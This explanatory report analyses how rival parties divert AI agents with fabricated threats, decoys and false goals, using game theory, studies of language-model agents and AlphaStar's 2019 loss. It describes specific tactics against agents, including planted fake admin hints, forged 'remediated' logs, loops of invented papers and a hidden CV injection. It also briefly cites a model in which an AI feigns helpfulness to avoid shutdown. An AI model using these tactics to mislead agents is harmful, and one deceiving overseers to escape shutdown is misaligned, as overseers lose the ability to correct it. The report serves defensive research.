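# Diverting competing AI agents with fabricated threats and false goals

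## What it means to divert an AI agent with a false signal

An artificial agent that competes with others or guards something has to decide where to use its time, money, computing power or forces on a map. It bases these decisions on signals about the world, which others can often fake. Diversion is the shift of scarce resources from useful work to a danger that does not exist or a prize that is worth nothing. Generals and card players have long tried this on each other. This report examines what happens when a computer program is deceived this way, and when the deception is worth the effort. The target agent is the program that the signal misleads. The rival is the person, firm or other program that sends the signal and gains from the waste.

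An agent, in the broad sense, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, as a program that plays a strategy game does. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) use "AI agents" more narrowly, for autonomous software that acts in digital environments on behalf of human principals, such as an assistant that searches and negotiates for its owner. The goal is what the designers or users want done. A program can only optimise something it can compute, so they give it a proxy metric, like points scored or alarms answered. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the metric as an imperfect stand-in for the goal. Much of what one agent can do to another depends on the difference between the metric and the goal.

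Many recent experiments use language-model agents. A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An expert from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, stresses that the model only ever predicts the next token. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in a set format to run a command or open a web page, ordinary software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLSD* that the user's task, the history of the work and whatever the tools have returned sit together in one context, and the model has to judge from meaning which parts carry authority. Tokens cost money and tool calls take time, so a rival can use up the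 agent's budget.

### The four parts of the trick

A warehouse has a front door, a back door and one night guard, who cannot see both doors at once. His orders are to go to any door where he hears a noise and stay there for twenty minutes. A thief throws gravel at the front door three times an hour while an accomplice carries boxes out the back.

The trick works only if the rival can easily fake a signal, as it can with gravel. The target must also follow a rule that makes it use a resource when it detects the signal, as the guard's orders do. That resource must be scarce, and three handfuls of gravel an hour take up all of the guard's attention. Finally, the rival must gain something from the waste, in this case the boxes.

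If any one part is missing, the trick fails or becomes something else. If the guard responded only to a sensor on the glass, the thief would have to break the glass. If the guard's orders limited each visit to one minute, a handful of gravel would distract him for only one minute. A second guard would keep the back door covered. If hail made the noise, the guard would lose the same hour, but this would be an ordinary false alarm, and it would coincide with the van's arrival only by chance. This difference matters for design because a system that copes well with a natural rate of false alarms can do badly against someone who chooses when they happen.

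The same parts appear in software. Suppose an agent is searching a website for security holes, and the site's owner adds a line to one page mentioning an administrators' area that leads nowhere. The line is the signal, which takes little effort to make, and the owner gains if the real hole stays hidden. The scarce resource is the agent's time and calls to the model, which were limited to thirty minutes and 200 calls in the tests of Golinelli and colleagues. Only the response rule differs much from the guard's. It is a learned tendency to follow up such hints rather than a written rule, so the owner has to guess at it or find it by trial.

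Well before language-model agents existed, researchers used security games to model how a defender with limited resources can protect many targets. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes these games, in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and an attacker makes the best reply to it. One such model, ARMOR, went into use at Los Angeles International Airport. In the basic game, the attacker only chooses where to strike. Diversion adds an earlier move, because the attacker can first send a false signal and then strike where the defender has reduced its protection. The attacker can do this without messaging the defender, since Schroeder de Witt also counts changing a shared environment as a form of interaction between agents.

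### Fabricated threats, false goals and their neighbours

A fabricated threat is a false or much exaggerated signal of danger that provokes a defence which uses up the target's time or resources. Exaggeration counts because a small raid can pull a whole army home, which is roughly how a human player beat AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, in 2019. A false goal offers the target something to gain. For example, a thief might leave a note about a lost wallet and a reward, and a guard might spend his night searching the yard for it. A decoy is a fake asset, route, document or unit whose only use is to mislead, and it can serve as a threat or a goal. A honeypot is a decoy computer system that its owner sets up to attract, detect or occupy intruders.

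A false threat wastes as much of an agent's time as a false prize, but it is harder to resist. Even a sceptical agent has reason to investigate a doubtful threat, because it may lose everything it was guarding if the threat is real, whereas turning down a doubtful prize loses it only one opportunity.

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with both. It is text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. The Record, a news outlet, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. The usual defences try to separate instructions from data, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns that they impose this distinction on a technology that does not have it built in.

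A false signal, by contrast, need not contain an order. Golinelli and colleagues describe a forged log entry that marks a security problem as "remediated". An agent that reads it may drop the investigation although nobody told it to stop. Strictly, this is the reverse of a diversion, because the agent then investigates too little. As a rough test, text is a false signal if it would still mislead a reader who never takes orders from strangers. Even a perfect filter for hidden commands would not stop such text. False signals and instructions can overlap, since a note on a web page that advises the reader to check a fake address is both evidence and an instruction.

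Extortion differs in another way. The extortionist makes a real threat, such as burning down a warehouse unless the owner pays, and wants the victim to know about it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) traces deception to information asymmetries, where one party knows something the other does not, and traces threats and extortion to failures of commitment and trust. Better information would end the gravel trick, but it would not help an owner who already knows the arsonist's threat is real. A bluffing extortionist falls between the two cases, because his threat is false but he wants payment and gains nothing from merely wasting a guard's time.

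A rival who breaks into the machine running the agent does not need signals, because he can rewrite the agent's goal or alter its output. Manheim calls this goal co-option and distinguishes it from input spoofing, where the opponent fabricates evidence that the agent takes in as data. The distinction is less clear when the rival sits between the agent and its tools. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who can change what a tool returns, but not the agent's instructions or internal state. Under Manheim's scheme, this would apparently be co-option if the rival tampered with the results on their way to the agent and spoofing if he planted pages for a search engine to find, although the agent receives the same text in both cases.

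### Where the fault can lie

Suppose the guard has spent the whole night at the front door. He may have held a false belief and mistaken the gravel for a burglar. He may have had a bad goal, going even though he knew it was gravel because the firm pays him for each noise he investigates. Or he may have allocated his time badly. He thought a burglar was unlikely and wanted the stock safe, but he has a habit of staying until he is certain. A program can have the same faults, if "belief" means only the estimate on which its actions depend.

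Agents can go to the same place for different reasons, so we can't tell why an agent went somewhere just from a record of where it went. Golinelli and colleagues' system logs each time an agent requests a fake address. They treat the log as proof that the agent engaged with the address, but not that it believed the address was real, since an agent may look once and move on.

Finding the fault requires changing one thing at a time. The first test is to show the guard the thief with gravel in his hand. If he returns to his rounds, he had been acting on a false belief. If he stays, the next test is to pay him for stock kept safe instead of noises investigated. If he then returns to his rounds, the metric was to blame. Bad allocation is easiest to detect while the guard is still uncertain, by comparing the time he spends with his own estimates. For example, if he thinks the chance of a burglar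 is one in a hundred, a burglary at the front would cost 10,000 dollars, and each minute away from the back door costs five dollars in expected losses, the check is worth at most 100 dollars, or twenty minutes. If he stays for three hours on the same odds, he is staying longer than his own estimates justify.

By the same arithmetic, an agent can lose time to a fake without making a mistake. At those odds, a short check after the first noise was a sound bet. A single successful diversion is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the agent, and what it does after the fifth handful of gravel is more informative. A competent guard lowers his estimate of the threat with every empty check, and a better one also suspects a distraction and checks the back door. Disengagement, which means abandoning a false lead and returning to the task, is therefore worth measuring separately.

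The diagnosis is harder with language-model agents. Researchers can question the model or read its written reasoning, but neither the answers nor the reasoning is sure to match what drives its actions. Zhan and colleagues try to separate the faults by designing different attacks. Some feed the agent false statements, while others lead it round a loop of invented academic papers that cite one another. They hold that the loop wastes the agent's steps whatever the agent believes. This claim is probably too strong, because an agent that looks up an invented paper presumably takes the paper to exist, and their agents entered crude fakes less often than polished ones. But even an agent that firmly believes in the papers has no reason to go round the loop twice, so repeating the loop does look like a fault in how the agent allocates its steps.

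Other researchers classify traps by the part of the system they target. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports a scheme that sorts them by whether they act on an agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, on its dealings with other agents, or on its human supervisor. This helps a defender decide what to protect, but it does not identify the flaw that let the trap work. A fake reading that enters through perception can expose a bad goal or a wasteful response rule as easily as an estimate that relies too heavily on the reading.

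### What a study can measure

Wasted effort is the simplest harm to count. Golinelli and colleagues record turns (calls to the model), tool calls and tokens separately from success, since an agent may reach the right answer after doing twice the work. Zhan and colleagues use a ratio:

budget waste = visits to fake items ÷ visits to all items, real and fake

An agent that looks up eight papers, four of them inventions, has a budget waste of one half.

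To tell whether a false signal made an agent fail its task, researchers must compare runs with the signal to runs without it. Golinelli and colleagues subtract the success rate with the signal from the success rate without it. They exclude tasks that the agents can hardly do even without the signal, because the signal can't lower those success rates much. A low failure count can also mislead, because an agent that barely uses its tools will seldom be diverted. Zhan and colleagues argue that researchers should call such an agent untested rather than robust.

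It is harder to measure whether the agent missed a real threat, or what the rival gained, because the study must include a real threat and a rival with something to win. A puzzle with a false clue has neither. Wasted effort can't substitute for these measures. The guard may lose four hours on a night when the accomplice is ill and the thief gains nothing, or he may lose only two minutes while the van drives off. In a game with one winner and one loser, anything that sets the target agent back helps the rival, but in a market or a war the rival also has to spend resources on the fakes, and both sides can end up worse off.

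No single kind of evidence covers all of these harms. A mathematical model can state exactly when a false signal benefits its sender, but only for agents that behave as the model assumes. Matches against game-playing programs have a live opponent and a clear result, but only within the rules of one game. Simulations with language-model agents place the rival and the target in the same invented world, where researchers can read what both write. In tests of task contamination, researchers add misleading material to an agent's surroundings without changing the task or its correct solution. These tests give the clearest proof that the material caused the loss, but they usually include no rival that could adapt or benefit. Work on decoys against AI attackers reverses the usual roles, since the intruder is the target and the defender benefits from the time the intruder wastes. Reports from markets,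 war and systems in use involve real stakes, but nobody can rerun the events without the false signal.

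## Theory: when a false signal pays

An agent that optimises a metric can fail on its own, for instance by finding a way to score points without doing the job. Manheim sorts the failures that require another agent into five modes. Accidental steering happens when several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not expect. For example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Coordination failure happens when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, such as by spending their funds outbidding one another. In adversarial optimisation, an opponent knows where the victim's model of the world is poor and exploits those weaknesses. Input spoofing and filtering covers both fabricating and hiding evidence. The fifth mode is goal co-option.

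Diversion falls under adversarial optimisation and input spoofing, because accidental steering and coordination failure need no hostile party and goal co-option needs no false signal. Manheim's small formal models of adversarial optimisation and spoofing show how a rival can mislead an agent. They leave out the downsides of deception for the rival, so working out when deceiving is worthwhile also takes some game theory.

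### Baits that win because they are noisy

Manheim's Model 3.1, which he calls adversarial goal poisoning, has four parts:

- victim's goal: x
- victim's metric: X, which follows a normal distribution with mean x and variance σ²(y)
- opponent's goal: −x
- opponent's metric: X and y

The victim wants x to be high but sees only X, which is x plus a random error. The size of the error depends on y, which the opponent can see. Since the opponent wants x to be low, it looks for options with a large error and a low true value, and lets the victim choose among them. (Manheim has the opponent look for a small X, but the argument seems to need a small x, because the victim will pick the largest X it can find.)

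Suppose an agent scores ten honest options, each worth 10, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. A rival adds ten baits, each worth 0, whose scores have an error of standard deviation 10. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best honest score averages about 11.5 and the best bait score about 15.4. An agent that takes the top score picks a bait about 73% of the time and gets an average value of 2.7 instead of 10. Each bait's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent loses because it acts only on the highest score, which is likely to be an overestimate.

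If the agent knew how noisy each score was, it could give less weight to the unreliable ones. Half of the options are worth 10 and half are worth 0, so before seeing any scores the agent should expect 5, with a variance of 25. The standard correction starts from 5 and moves a fraction of the way towards the score, where the fraction is 25 ÷ (25 + the variance of the error). For an honest option the fraction is 25/26, and a score of 11.5 becomes 11.3. For a bait it is only 1/5, and 15.4 becomes 7.1. A bait would now need a score above 36 to win, which happens well under 1% of the time. The correction leaves the agent's goal unchanged and only stops it from treating noisy scores as exact.

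Manheim also considers agents that optimise less hard, such as Taylor's quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. He thinks this can stop an agent from exploiting others but does not protect it from being exploited. In the example, it does help when the rival adds only ten baits. Most baits score badly, so a random pick from the top ten of the twenty scores is a bait less than one time in five. But if the rival adds a hundred baits, the top half of the list holds about 45 baits and the ten honest options, and a random pick is a bait four times out of five. Manheim's conclusion therefore holds where baits are easy to make in large numbers.

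### Planted evidence

In Model 4.1, input spoofing, the opponent generates some of the events in the victim's data, rather than exploiting errors that are already there as in Model 3.1. The victim receives public data about the state of the world at a given time, builds a model from them and chooses the actions that the model predicts will have the best outcome. For example, if a shop's purchasing program ranks suppliers by their reviews, a supplier might write a few hundred false ones. Traders do something similar when they place orders that they intend to cancel. Discounting for noise does not help much, because the opponent can make the false reviews as consistent as it likes.

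In Model 4.2, active input spoofing, the only change is that the victim uses active learning, meaning it chooses what data to collect next, usually where it expects to learn most. The opponent can therefore prepare sources that look informative. Manheim's examples are honeypots and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. Of his models, this is the closest to diversion, because the victim spends effort collecting the data and also draws wrong conclusions from them.

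Suppose an agent has a hundred queries and always puts the next one to the source whose answers it can predict least. A rival can capture all hundred by offering a source that answers at random. After fifty answers the agent is no better at predicting the next one, so the source still looks like the best place to learn. An agent that measured how much its predictions had improved would switch to another source after a few queries. The rival exploits the first agent's rule for allocating queries, without having to change that agent's goal of learning about the world or its beliefs about any particular answer.

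The opponent can also hide true evidence, which Manheim lists as Model 4.3. He notes that this can work much like spoofing in systems where nobody can insert false data. Hiding evidence usually makes an agent do too little, but it can also make one do too much. For example, a guard who never hears that the last forty alarms were false will keep answering them.

### A game of false alarms

An example with invented numbers can show when a false signal pays. The target is a program that guards a company's network. In 10% of periods, somebody attacks the network, which always sets off the alarm. The program can respond to an alarm by shutting down part of the network, which costs 20 and stops any attack. If it ignores a real attack, it loses 100. In the other 90% of periods, a rival company that has no part in the real attacks can spend 5 to set off the alarm, and it gains whatever the program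 wastes. The program cannot tell false alarms from real ones.

| After an alarm | The attack is real | The alarm is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Target answers | Target loses 20 | Target loses 20, rival is 15 ahead |
| Target ignores it | Target loses 100 | Target loses nothing, rival is 5 behind |

If every alarm were true, the target would answer them all and lose 20 in one period out of ten, or 2 a period on average. If it also answers every alarm when facing the rival, each fake alarm puts the rival 15 ahead. The rival therefore fakes an alarm in every quiet period, and the target loses 20 in every period.

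A target that noticed this would change its rule. When an alarm rings in every period, only one in ten is real, so the target loses 10 on average by ignoring an alarm and 20 by answering it. But if the target ignores all alarms, the rival gains nothing from fakes and stops sending them. Every alarm is then real, and the target should answer again. The same cycle occurs in inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to check on somebody who may be breaking a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) points out that, whatever the two players do, one of them would want to switch.

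The way out of the circle is for both players to act at random, with frequencies that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Let f be the share of quiet periods in which the rival fakes. Alarms then ring in 0.1 + 0.9f of all periods. The target is indifferent between answering and ignoring when the chance that an alarm is real, times 100, equals 20. That chance must therefore be 1/5:

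0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9f) = 1/5, which gives f = 4/9

The rival is indifferent when a fake earns what it costs. If the target answers a share r of alarms, a fake earns 20r on average:

20r = 5, which gives r = 1/4

Alarms now ring in half of all periods, and the target loses 20 on average per alarm whether it answers or not, so it loses an average of 10 per period. It would lose the same amount if it ignored every alarm, since 10% of 100 is also 10, so the alarm system is now worthless to it.

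Only 2 of those 10 units go on answering fakes. Another 0.5 goes on answering real attacks, and the remaining 7.5 is damage from real attacks that the target ignored. Most of the harm from the fakes comes from what they do to the target's trust in true alarms, and a count of wasted responses would miss it. The rival, meanwhile, makes no profit. It spends 2 a period on fakes and gains 2 from them. Faking pays only against a target that answers more than a quarter of its alarms or, in general, when

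share of alarms answered × waste per answer > cost of a fake

In equilibrium, raising the cost of a fake does not help the target until that cost exceeds the 20 the rival can gain, at which point the rival stops faking. If a fake cost 10, the target would answer half of its alarms instead of a quarter, but the rival would still fake in 4/9 of quiet periods, because that frequency depends only on the target's own costs. The target's loss would still be 10.

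The size of the loss from an ignored attack also matters. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the target would do best to answer every alarm even if nine in ten were fake, since it would lose 100 on average by ignoring one. The rival would then send a false alarm in every quiet period, and the target would lose 20 a period despite making no mistakes.

### Bluffs and signals

The same arithmetic applies to bluffing in poker. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets 100 into a pot of 100. He risks 100 to win 100, so his bluff breaks even if his opponent calls half the time. The opponent risks 100 to win 200, so a call breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. As in the alarm game, each player's best frequency depends on the other's gains and losses. Answering an alarm is like folding, because the player accepts a small certain loss to avoid a larger one. Bluffs are much more common in the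 alarm game, where four alarms in five are fake, because ignoring a real attack loses five times as much as answering an alarm.

Manheim also describes slow play, in which a player with a strong hand bets low so that others put more money into the pot. This corresponds to a false goal, because the opponents spend money thinking they can win rather than out of fear.

Economists study both tricks as signalling games. The sender knows something the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver forms a belief and acts on it. In a cheap-talk game, the message has no direct effect on either player's payoff. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) analyses a cheap-talk game in which the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong. It distinguishes three kinds of equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium the message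 reveals the truth, in a pooling equilibrium it reveals nothing, and in a partially separating equilibrium it changes the receiver's belief but leaves some uncertainty. A separating equilibrium cannot exist in this game, because a sender who wants to mislead will not use messages that reveal the truth.

The alarm game is partially separating. An attack always sets off the alarm and a quiet period does so 4/9 of the time, so an alarm raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 20%, while silence means there is no attack. Unlike cheap talk, the game lowers the sender's payoff for a false message. Pawlick and colleagues credit the economist Navin Kartik with this idea and explain how it joins two older kinds of model. With no penalty for lying, the game is cheap talk, and with an infinite penalty, the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. A fake with a penalty of 5 falls between these extremes,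 as do most of the fakes an AI agent is likely to meet.

### Checking, and committing to check

Suppose the target can spend 3 to find out whether an alarm is real before it answers. If it checks every alarm, a fake makes it waste only 3 while the rival spends 5, so the rival stops sending fakes. The target then spends 3 + 20 on each real attack, or an average of 2.3 a period, which is nearly as good as if there were no fakes.

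But once the fakes have stopped, every check wastes 3. A target that decides afresh at each alarm will want to skip the check, which gives the rival a reason to start faking again. A target that has committed to checking avoids this problem, but the check also helps one that hasn't. The target loses 20 if it answers without checking, and 3 plus 20 times the chance that the alarm is real if it checks first. The two losses are equal when that chance is 85%. The rival brings it to 85% by faking in about 2% of quiet periods, and the target keeps the rival at that rate by checking 15 of every 17 alarms. The target then loses about 2.35 a period. The check reduces its loss by more than 7, and commitment would reduce it by only another 0.05.

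It matters more that a check takes fewer resources than a fake. If a fake reduced the rival's payoff by only 1, the rival would gain 2 from every check it provoked and would fake in every quiet period. The target would still do best to check each time, losing 5 a period. This case is probably more common for software agents, because text and network requests take almost no resources to produce. For these agents, a check has to use very few resources to deter a rival.

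The check must also be accurate. If one fake in ten passed as a real attack, the rival would gain 3 from the check and an average of 2 from mistaken responses for each fake, just enough to break even. Any higher error rate would make faking worthwhile again. If the check also missed one real attack in ten, the target's loss would rise from 2.3 to 3.1 a period.

Pawlick and colleagues study when a false signal benefits the sender if the receiver has an imperfect lie detector. They prove that a detector tuned to catch as many lies as possible makes senders more honest than one tuned to avoid false accusations. Their numerical results suggest that the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal. In some numerical examples, with certain payoffs, a more accurate detector helps the deceiver. These examples show that the effect can occur, but not that it is common. It may occur because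 a receiver who trusts the detector starts to act on messages he would otherwise have disregarded.

Commitment is worth more when the target cannot check alarms. If the target binds itself to answering slightly fewer than a quarter of its alarms, fakes become unprofitable and every alarm is real. The target then loses 20 on the roughly one quarter of attacks it answers and 100 on the rest. That averages about 80 per attack, so it loses about 8 a period instead of 10. The target behaves almost as it does in the mixed equilibrium, but the rival now knows that it will not return to answering more often.

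*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) applies this idea to an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. With one inspection for two nights, and a penalty for a caught thief equal to the value of a theft, the inspector should inspect on the first night one time in three. Inspecting then leaves the second night unguarded, but if he waits, the thief can work out that he must inspect on the second night. If a detected theft is bad for both sides, the game is not zero-sum, and the inspector does better by committing to the same random schedule, because the thief then doesn't steal while an inspection remains. Without the commitment, the thief would sometimes steal.

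A program seems well suited to such commitments, since its owner can publish the rule it follows, though the rival must still believe that the program uses that rule. An agent whose responses come from training has no such rule to publish, so its owner could at best show test results.

Refusing extortion is also a kind of commitment, but it does not carry over well to fake alarms. A victim known never to pay gives an extortionist no reason to make a threat, and a target in the alarm game that never responded would likewise put an end to the fakes. But the real attackers demand nothing and come in 10% of periods whatever the target does. A target that ignores them loses an average of 10 per period, five times what it would lose in a game with only true alarms. An agent can apply a policy of refusal only once it knows that somebody sent a signal to influence it, and it does not know this when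 the signal may or may not be fake.

### Deception when the players see different games

The target in the alarm game knows that fakes exist and what they cost. Hypergame theory drops this assumption. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes a hypergame as a collection of perceived games, one for each player. These games may differ in who is playing, which actions are possible and what each player wants. In the survey's example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, but one of them does not know that scissors is allowed, so he thinks paper cannot lose. In hypergame theory, the result is called strategic surprise.

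A target that has never thought of fakes is in the same position. It believes every alarm means an attack, so it answers every one and expects to lose 2 a period. In the survey's terms, the target underperceives the game because its view leaves out something real. A target that took every silence for a hidden attack would make the opposite error, overperception. A hypergame is first-level if neither player suspects that the other sees a different game, and second-level if at least one does. A rival who knows that the target has never considered fakes is playing at the second level and can count on gaining 15 from each fake.

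The target's ignorance should not last. If attacks come in 10% of periods, the chance of attacks in five consecutive periods is 1 in 100,000. A target that counted its alarms would soon have strong evidence that its picture of the game was wrong. The theory does not cover whether an agent will count them or what it will conclude from the count. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that use hypergames in ways suited to artificial agents, and found that practical systems often rely on simplified versions of the theory.

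A deceiver can also include the other side's belief among the things it tries to control. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) gives the example of robbers who head for one of several banks while the police try to guess which. The robbers' reward is positive if they reach a bank when the police expect them elsewhere, and negative if the police have guessed right. Their best route may therefore start towards a false goal, a bank they don't intend to rob, and turn late, when the police have little time to change their minds. The detour makes the route longer. The police in the model don't plan and only update their belief by a fixed rule, which the robbers must know to find the best route. The paper also lists what a deceiver may not know, including what the observer believes, how that belief changes, and how it affects the deceiver's own reward.

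A program may not have beliefs, so *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines deception without them, by comparing the game with a second version in which the target can see the hidden fact. The sender has an incentive to signal the fact if it has reason to influence the target's decision in the original game but not in the second version. The sender has an incentive to deceive if, in addition, the target acts differently than it would if it saw the fact.

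In the higher-stakes alarm game, the rival always fakes and the target always answers. If the target could see which attacks were real, it would answer only those, and the rival would have no influence over it. Both conditions hold, so the rival has an incentive to deceive. The definition of influence compares the sender's strategy with a worse one, but in the mixed equilibrium of the original game, the rival exactly breaks even on fakes and has no worse strategy. Taken literally, the definition implies that the rival has no incentive to deceive there, although the target loses 8 more per period than it would without the fakes. This looks like an accident of how the definition treats ties, but mixed equilibria are common in bluffing games, so the definition would need fixing before anyone applied it to them.

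### Would a perfect goal protect the agent?

Manheim writes that the dynamics behind his failure modes "seem unavoidable" while certain basic problems remain unsolved, but near the end of the same paper he calls the failures "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". His pessimistic argument is that an agent's models always leave something out, and that other agents are especially hard to model because they are modelling it in return. He illustrates this with Texas Hold'em. Even without betting, the game has about 2.8 trillion possible situations for two players and over a thousand times as many for three. With betting, players must also work out what each bet reveals and which bets are meant to deceive.

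He contrasts this with a quote from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, who described such failures as "errors in specifying the objective, period". That description doesn't fit diversion, which can harm an agent with exactly the right goal. In the alarm game, the target aims only to keep its own losses low, which is what its owner wants. It still loses 10 a period instead of 2 solely because it doesn't know which alarms are real.

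Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if a sender can affect the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, the target does best when the sender is truthful. In their main example, a human must decide whether to shut down an AI system that is equally likely to share the human's aims or not. The human scores 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. A system that wants to avoid shutdown will behave helpfully in either case, so the human never shuts it down. The human then scores 0 on average instead of the 1 they would have scored knowing the truth, even though nothing is wrong with their objective. Russell's remark, though, was a comment on a list of programs that had gamed their own scores, and he may not have had rivals in mind.

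An agent still needs the right goal, since better information does not help a guard who is paid for each noise he investigates. An agent's goal can be wrong while its beliefs are accurate, and vice versa, so correcting one does not correct the other.

The two are harder to separate when an agent learns what to aim at from a signal. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the long-term cost of each action in each situation and updates its estimates after every step. An attacker alters the costs the program receives. If the false costs are bounded and always the same for the same action in the same situation, the estimates still settle down and learning seems to go well, but the resulting policy may be one the attacker chose.

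One of Huang and Zhu's examples is a drone whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal changes the reward. This could count as a false goal, since the drone now pursues the wrong thing, or as a false belief, since it is wrong about where it is. The second description seems better, because the designers' formula is unchanged and a true GPS reading would correct the error. Much the same is true of Manheim's noisy baits, where the victim's "metric" is an estimate of the true value and the solution was to estimate better.

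Huang and Zhu also show that such attacks have limits. They describe a "robust region" around the true costs, and an attacker whose false costs stay inside it cannot bring about the policy he wants. For example, if one action costs 4 and another costs 10, an attacker who can shift each figure by less than 3 cannot make the worse action appear to have the lower cost. The larger the gap between an agent's best option and the rest, the harder the agent is to mislead.

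This counts against the pessimistic reading of Manheim. An incomplete model does leave an agent open to some deception, but the losses need not be large. In the alarm game, a check that took few resources removed nearly all of them. Manheim himself cites work that essentially solved two-player Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A program that plays such a solution need not guess what sort of opponent it faces, because no opponent can beat it in the long run. He would presumably reply that poker has fixed rules and a known deck, while a rival in the world can invent a kind of fake that nobody has listed. That is a good reason to expect that some fakes will always work, but a weaker reason to think that they must keep working after the agent's designers have seen them.

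### What the models leave out

The target in the alarm game knows that attacks come in 10% of periods. If it believed the figure was 25%, it would answer every alarm, even if its rival sent a fake one in every quiet period, and would lose 20 per period instead of 10. Real agents rarely know such rates, and a rival that can inflate an agent's estimate may not need many fake alarms afterwards.

The rival in the game never carries out a real attack. A rival who did could wait until the fakes had eroded the target's trust, then strike knowing that three in four alarms go unanswered. He could also strike one place while the target responds to a fake at another, as the thief with the gravel did. The game can't represent this kind of diversion because the target has only one thing to guard and can always respond again. Von Stengel's inspector can run out of inspections, but he faces no false signals.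 None of these models combines a limited supply of responses, several places to protect and a rival who both fakes and attacks, although many real cases of diversion have all three.

Each period of the alarm game is also independent of the others, so the target cannot learn that alarms from one source are usually false, and the rival has no reputation to lose. A realistic agent might answer the first two alarms from a source and ignore the rest. The gain from faking would then depend on how easily the rival could find a new source.

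The equilibrium assumes that the players have already adjusted to each other, and that the target knows its costs, works out the odds and randomises correctly. A language-model agent that meets its first fake warning has done none of this and responds out of a habit it picked up in training. If that habit is to follow up every warning, the agent loses 20 a period, as the naive target does, and the rival keeps its profit until somebody changes how the agent responds.

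## Game-playing programs lured away from winning

The StarCraft II program AlphaStar brought its whole army home whenever a few enemy units flew into its base. A professional player won a live match against it in January 2019 by repeatedly making the army turn back.

### Two units against an army

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for more workers, buildings and soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game. Fog hides any part of the map that a player's units cannot see. Shamus Young, a game developer and critic, explains the main trade-off in The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*. A worker and a soldier each cost 50 resources, but a worker brings in 40 a minute and so pays for itself in 75 seconds, while a soldier earns nothing. A player who buys only workers can lose to a small early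 attack, but one who builds an army too early falls behind because the opponent's extra workers pay for still more workers. Players therefore use harassment, small raids that distract the opponent and force spending on defence.

In December 2018, AlphaStar won ten games in a row, five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind kept the results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019, when MaNa played one more game live against a new version. In a tweet that Fortune (2019) reproduces, TLO stressed how difficult it is to face an opponent that plays nothing like a human when you have no experience of it, but by January MaNa had five games of experience.

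According to Young, AlphaStar gained the upper hand as usual, through fast and accurate control of an army of a single unit type. When the army set off to finish MaNa, he flew two units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar brought the entire army back, and MaNa flew his units away as soon as it arrived. The army set off again, the two units returned and did a little more damage, and the army turned back again. This continued until MaNa had built an army large enough to win.

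The raid was an exaggerated threat rather than an invented one. The units were real, and MaNa did not disguise how few there were, but Young thinks AlphaStar could have safely ignored them and continued its attack.

Delay helped MaNa even though AlphaStar's workers also kept earning, because a lead shrinks in proportion when both sides add the same number of units. If AlphaStar had 60 soldiers to MaNa's 40 and each side added another 40, AlphaStar's lead would fall from 50% to 25%. MaNa could also use the time to build units that do well against the one type AlphaStar favoured. In the false-alarm game's terms, AlphaStar answered every alarm, and MaNa lost very little by raising each one because he got his units back.

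### Why the army kept turning back

Young argues in The Escapist that AlphaStar could not adapt. A human would have spotted the pattern and left a few units at home, built fixed defences, or built a flying unit or two to destroy the raiders. He compares AlphaStar to a computer opponent in Unreal Tournament, a 1999 shooting game. That opponent beat him easily in the open, but once he found the right corridor, it ran into his rockets there every time.

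Saying that AlphaStar "could not adapt" fits the match well but is probably too strong. AlphaStar's network does not change during a game, so it cannot learn then as it does in training. But it does have a memory, and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a later version that takes in everything it has observed since the game began. Such a program can respond to the fifth raid differently from the first if its training has rewarded it for doing so. AlphaStar may have struggled because it had never practised against this kind of raid.

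*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) lists three possible causes of AlphaStar's loss to MaNa. The new version had to move a camera as humans do and may have done this badly, whereas the December versions could see every part of the map outside the fog at once. The new version may also have had too little training. Or AlphaStar may have had obvious flaws all along, and MaNa needed six games to find one.

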